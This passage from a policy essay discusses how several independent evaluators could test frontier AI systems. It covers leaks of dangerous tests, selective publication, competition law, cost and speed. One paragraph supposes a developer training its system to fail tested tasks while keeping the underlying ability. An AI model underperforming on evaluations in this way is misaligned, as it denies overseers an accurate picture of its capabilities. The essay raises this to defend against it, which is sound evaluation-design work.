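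*Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for reporting results and a public collection covering 22,235 AI models and 2,273 benchmarks. This could save organisers a lot of work, but a common format cannot make two evaluators' errors independent. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that third-party auditors should take over measurement from developers. That would remove the developer's stake in the result, but a single auditor could still make a mistake that nobody else could detect.

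None of these proposals would send the same private snapshot to several evaluators and score the differences between their results. The network's exercises are the closest precedent, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise later than the one in July 2025.

### Leaks, rivals and money

Giving dangerous tests to several evaluators creates more opportunities for a leak. The organiser can reduce this risk by using harmless substitutes in the common core and leaving the dangerous tests to evaluators with secure facilities. For tests they choose themselves, evaluators would need to share only the scores and a description of the method.

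The organiser can also publish results selectively. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* distinguishes between information for the public, information for trusted experts, and information that should stay private. For a biological threat, the organiser could withhold the pathogen's name but publish how many evaluators thought the AI system had crossed the threshold.

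Tests can also leak to the developer, because evaluators' questions pass through its computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' private information. Until better technical methods are available, a contract could bar the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and an auditor could check that the developer complied.

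A test loses value once developers train towards it. TUFLOW's developer fixed the problems that the English benchmark had exposed, and those fixes also applied to real dam failures. An AI developer could instead train its system to refuse or fail the tested tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. The organiser should therefore replace most of the core tasks in each round, but reuse a few secret ones so that results can be compared between rounds. Developers would also find it harder to train towards tests that evaluators choose for themselves.

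Competition law generally restricts rivals from coordinating commercial decisions, and sharing details of unreleased products could raise suspicion. A comparison in which outside evaluators assess one company's AI system involves little contact between rivals. If several developers take part, the organiser can receive each one's information separately and keep release dates and prices out of the discussions. The organiser would still need legal advice in each country, especially if the companies planned to delay releases together in response to the results.

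Cost is a more difficult problem, but organisers can spend the money efficiently. If p evaluators each do n runs, and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is:

√[s_L² ÷ p + s_r² ÷ (p × n)]

With the variances from the Heron example, four evaluators doing three runs each have a typical error of 4.8 points. Eight evaluators doing one run each have a typical error of 3.5 points, with four fewer runs in total. Adding evaluators therefore reduces error more than repeating runs, although a new evaluator usually costs much more than a new run. Some repetition is still necessary to distinguish real differences between evaluators from chance variation.

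Limited tests may miss important results. Contributors to the open collection of evaluations often check their code on only part of a benchmark, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* acknowledges that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. UK AISI reports that France's institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. This is sensible for most risks, but a weak first test could miss the capability that would have justified a deeper one.

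### Can a comparison keep up?

The two rounds of flood model comparison in England took about four years and the comparison in Africa took two, but an AI system may be out of date within months.

The network has worked much faster. Its pilot ran in October and November 2024, and the next two exercises followed in February and July 2025, according to Adan and colleagues. These exercises relied heavily on public benchmarks, so a comparison with new tests and private snapshots would take longer. A permanent organiser could save time by agreeing contracts, security rules and the common core before a new AI system is ready.

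The results could also remain useful after the AI system is out of date. If evaluators typically differed by 9.5 points on the last system, a developer with only one outside assessment of the next system could use that figure as a provisional margin of error. Organisers of laboratory comparisons already use earlier rounds to set the accepted spread of results. The margin might be wrong for a system with very different abilities, so the organiser would need to measure it again each round.
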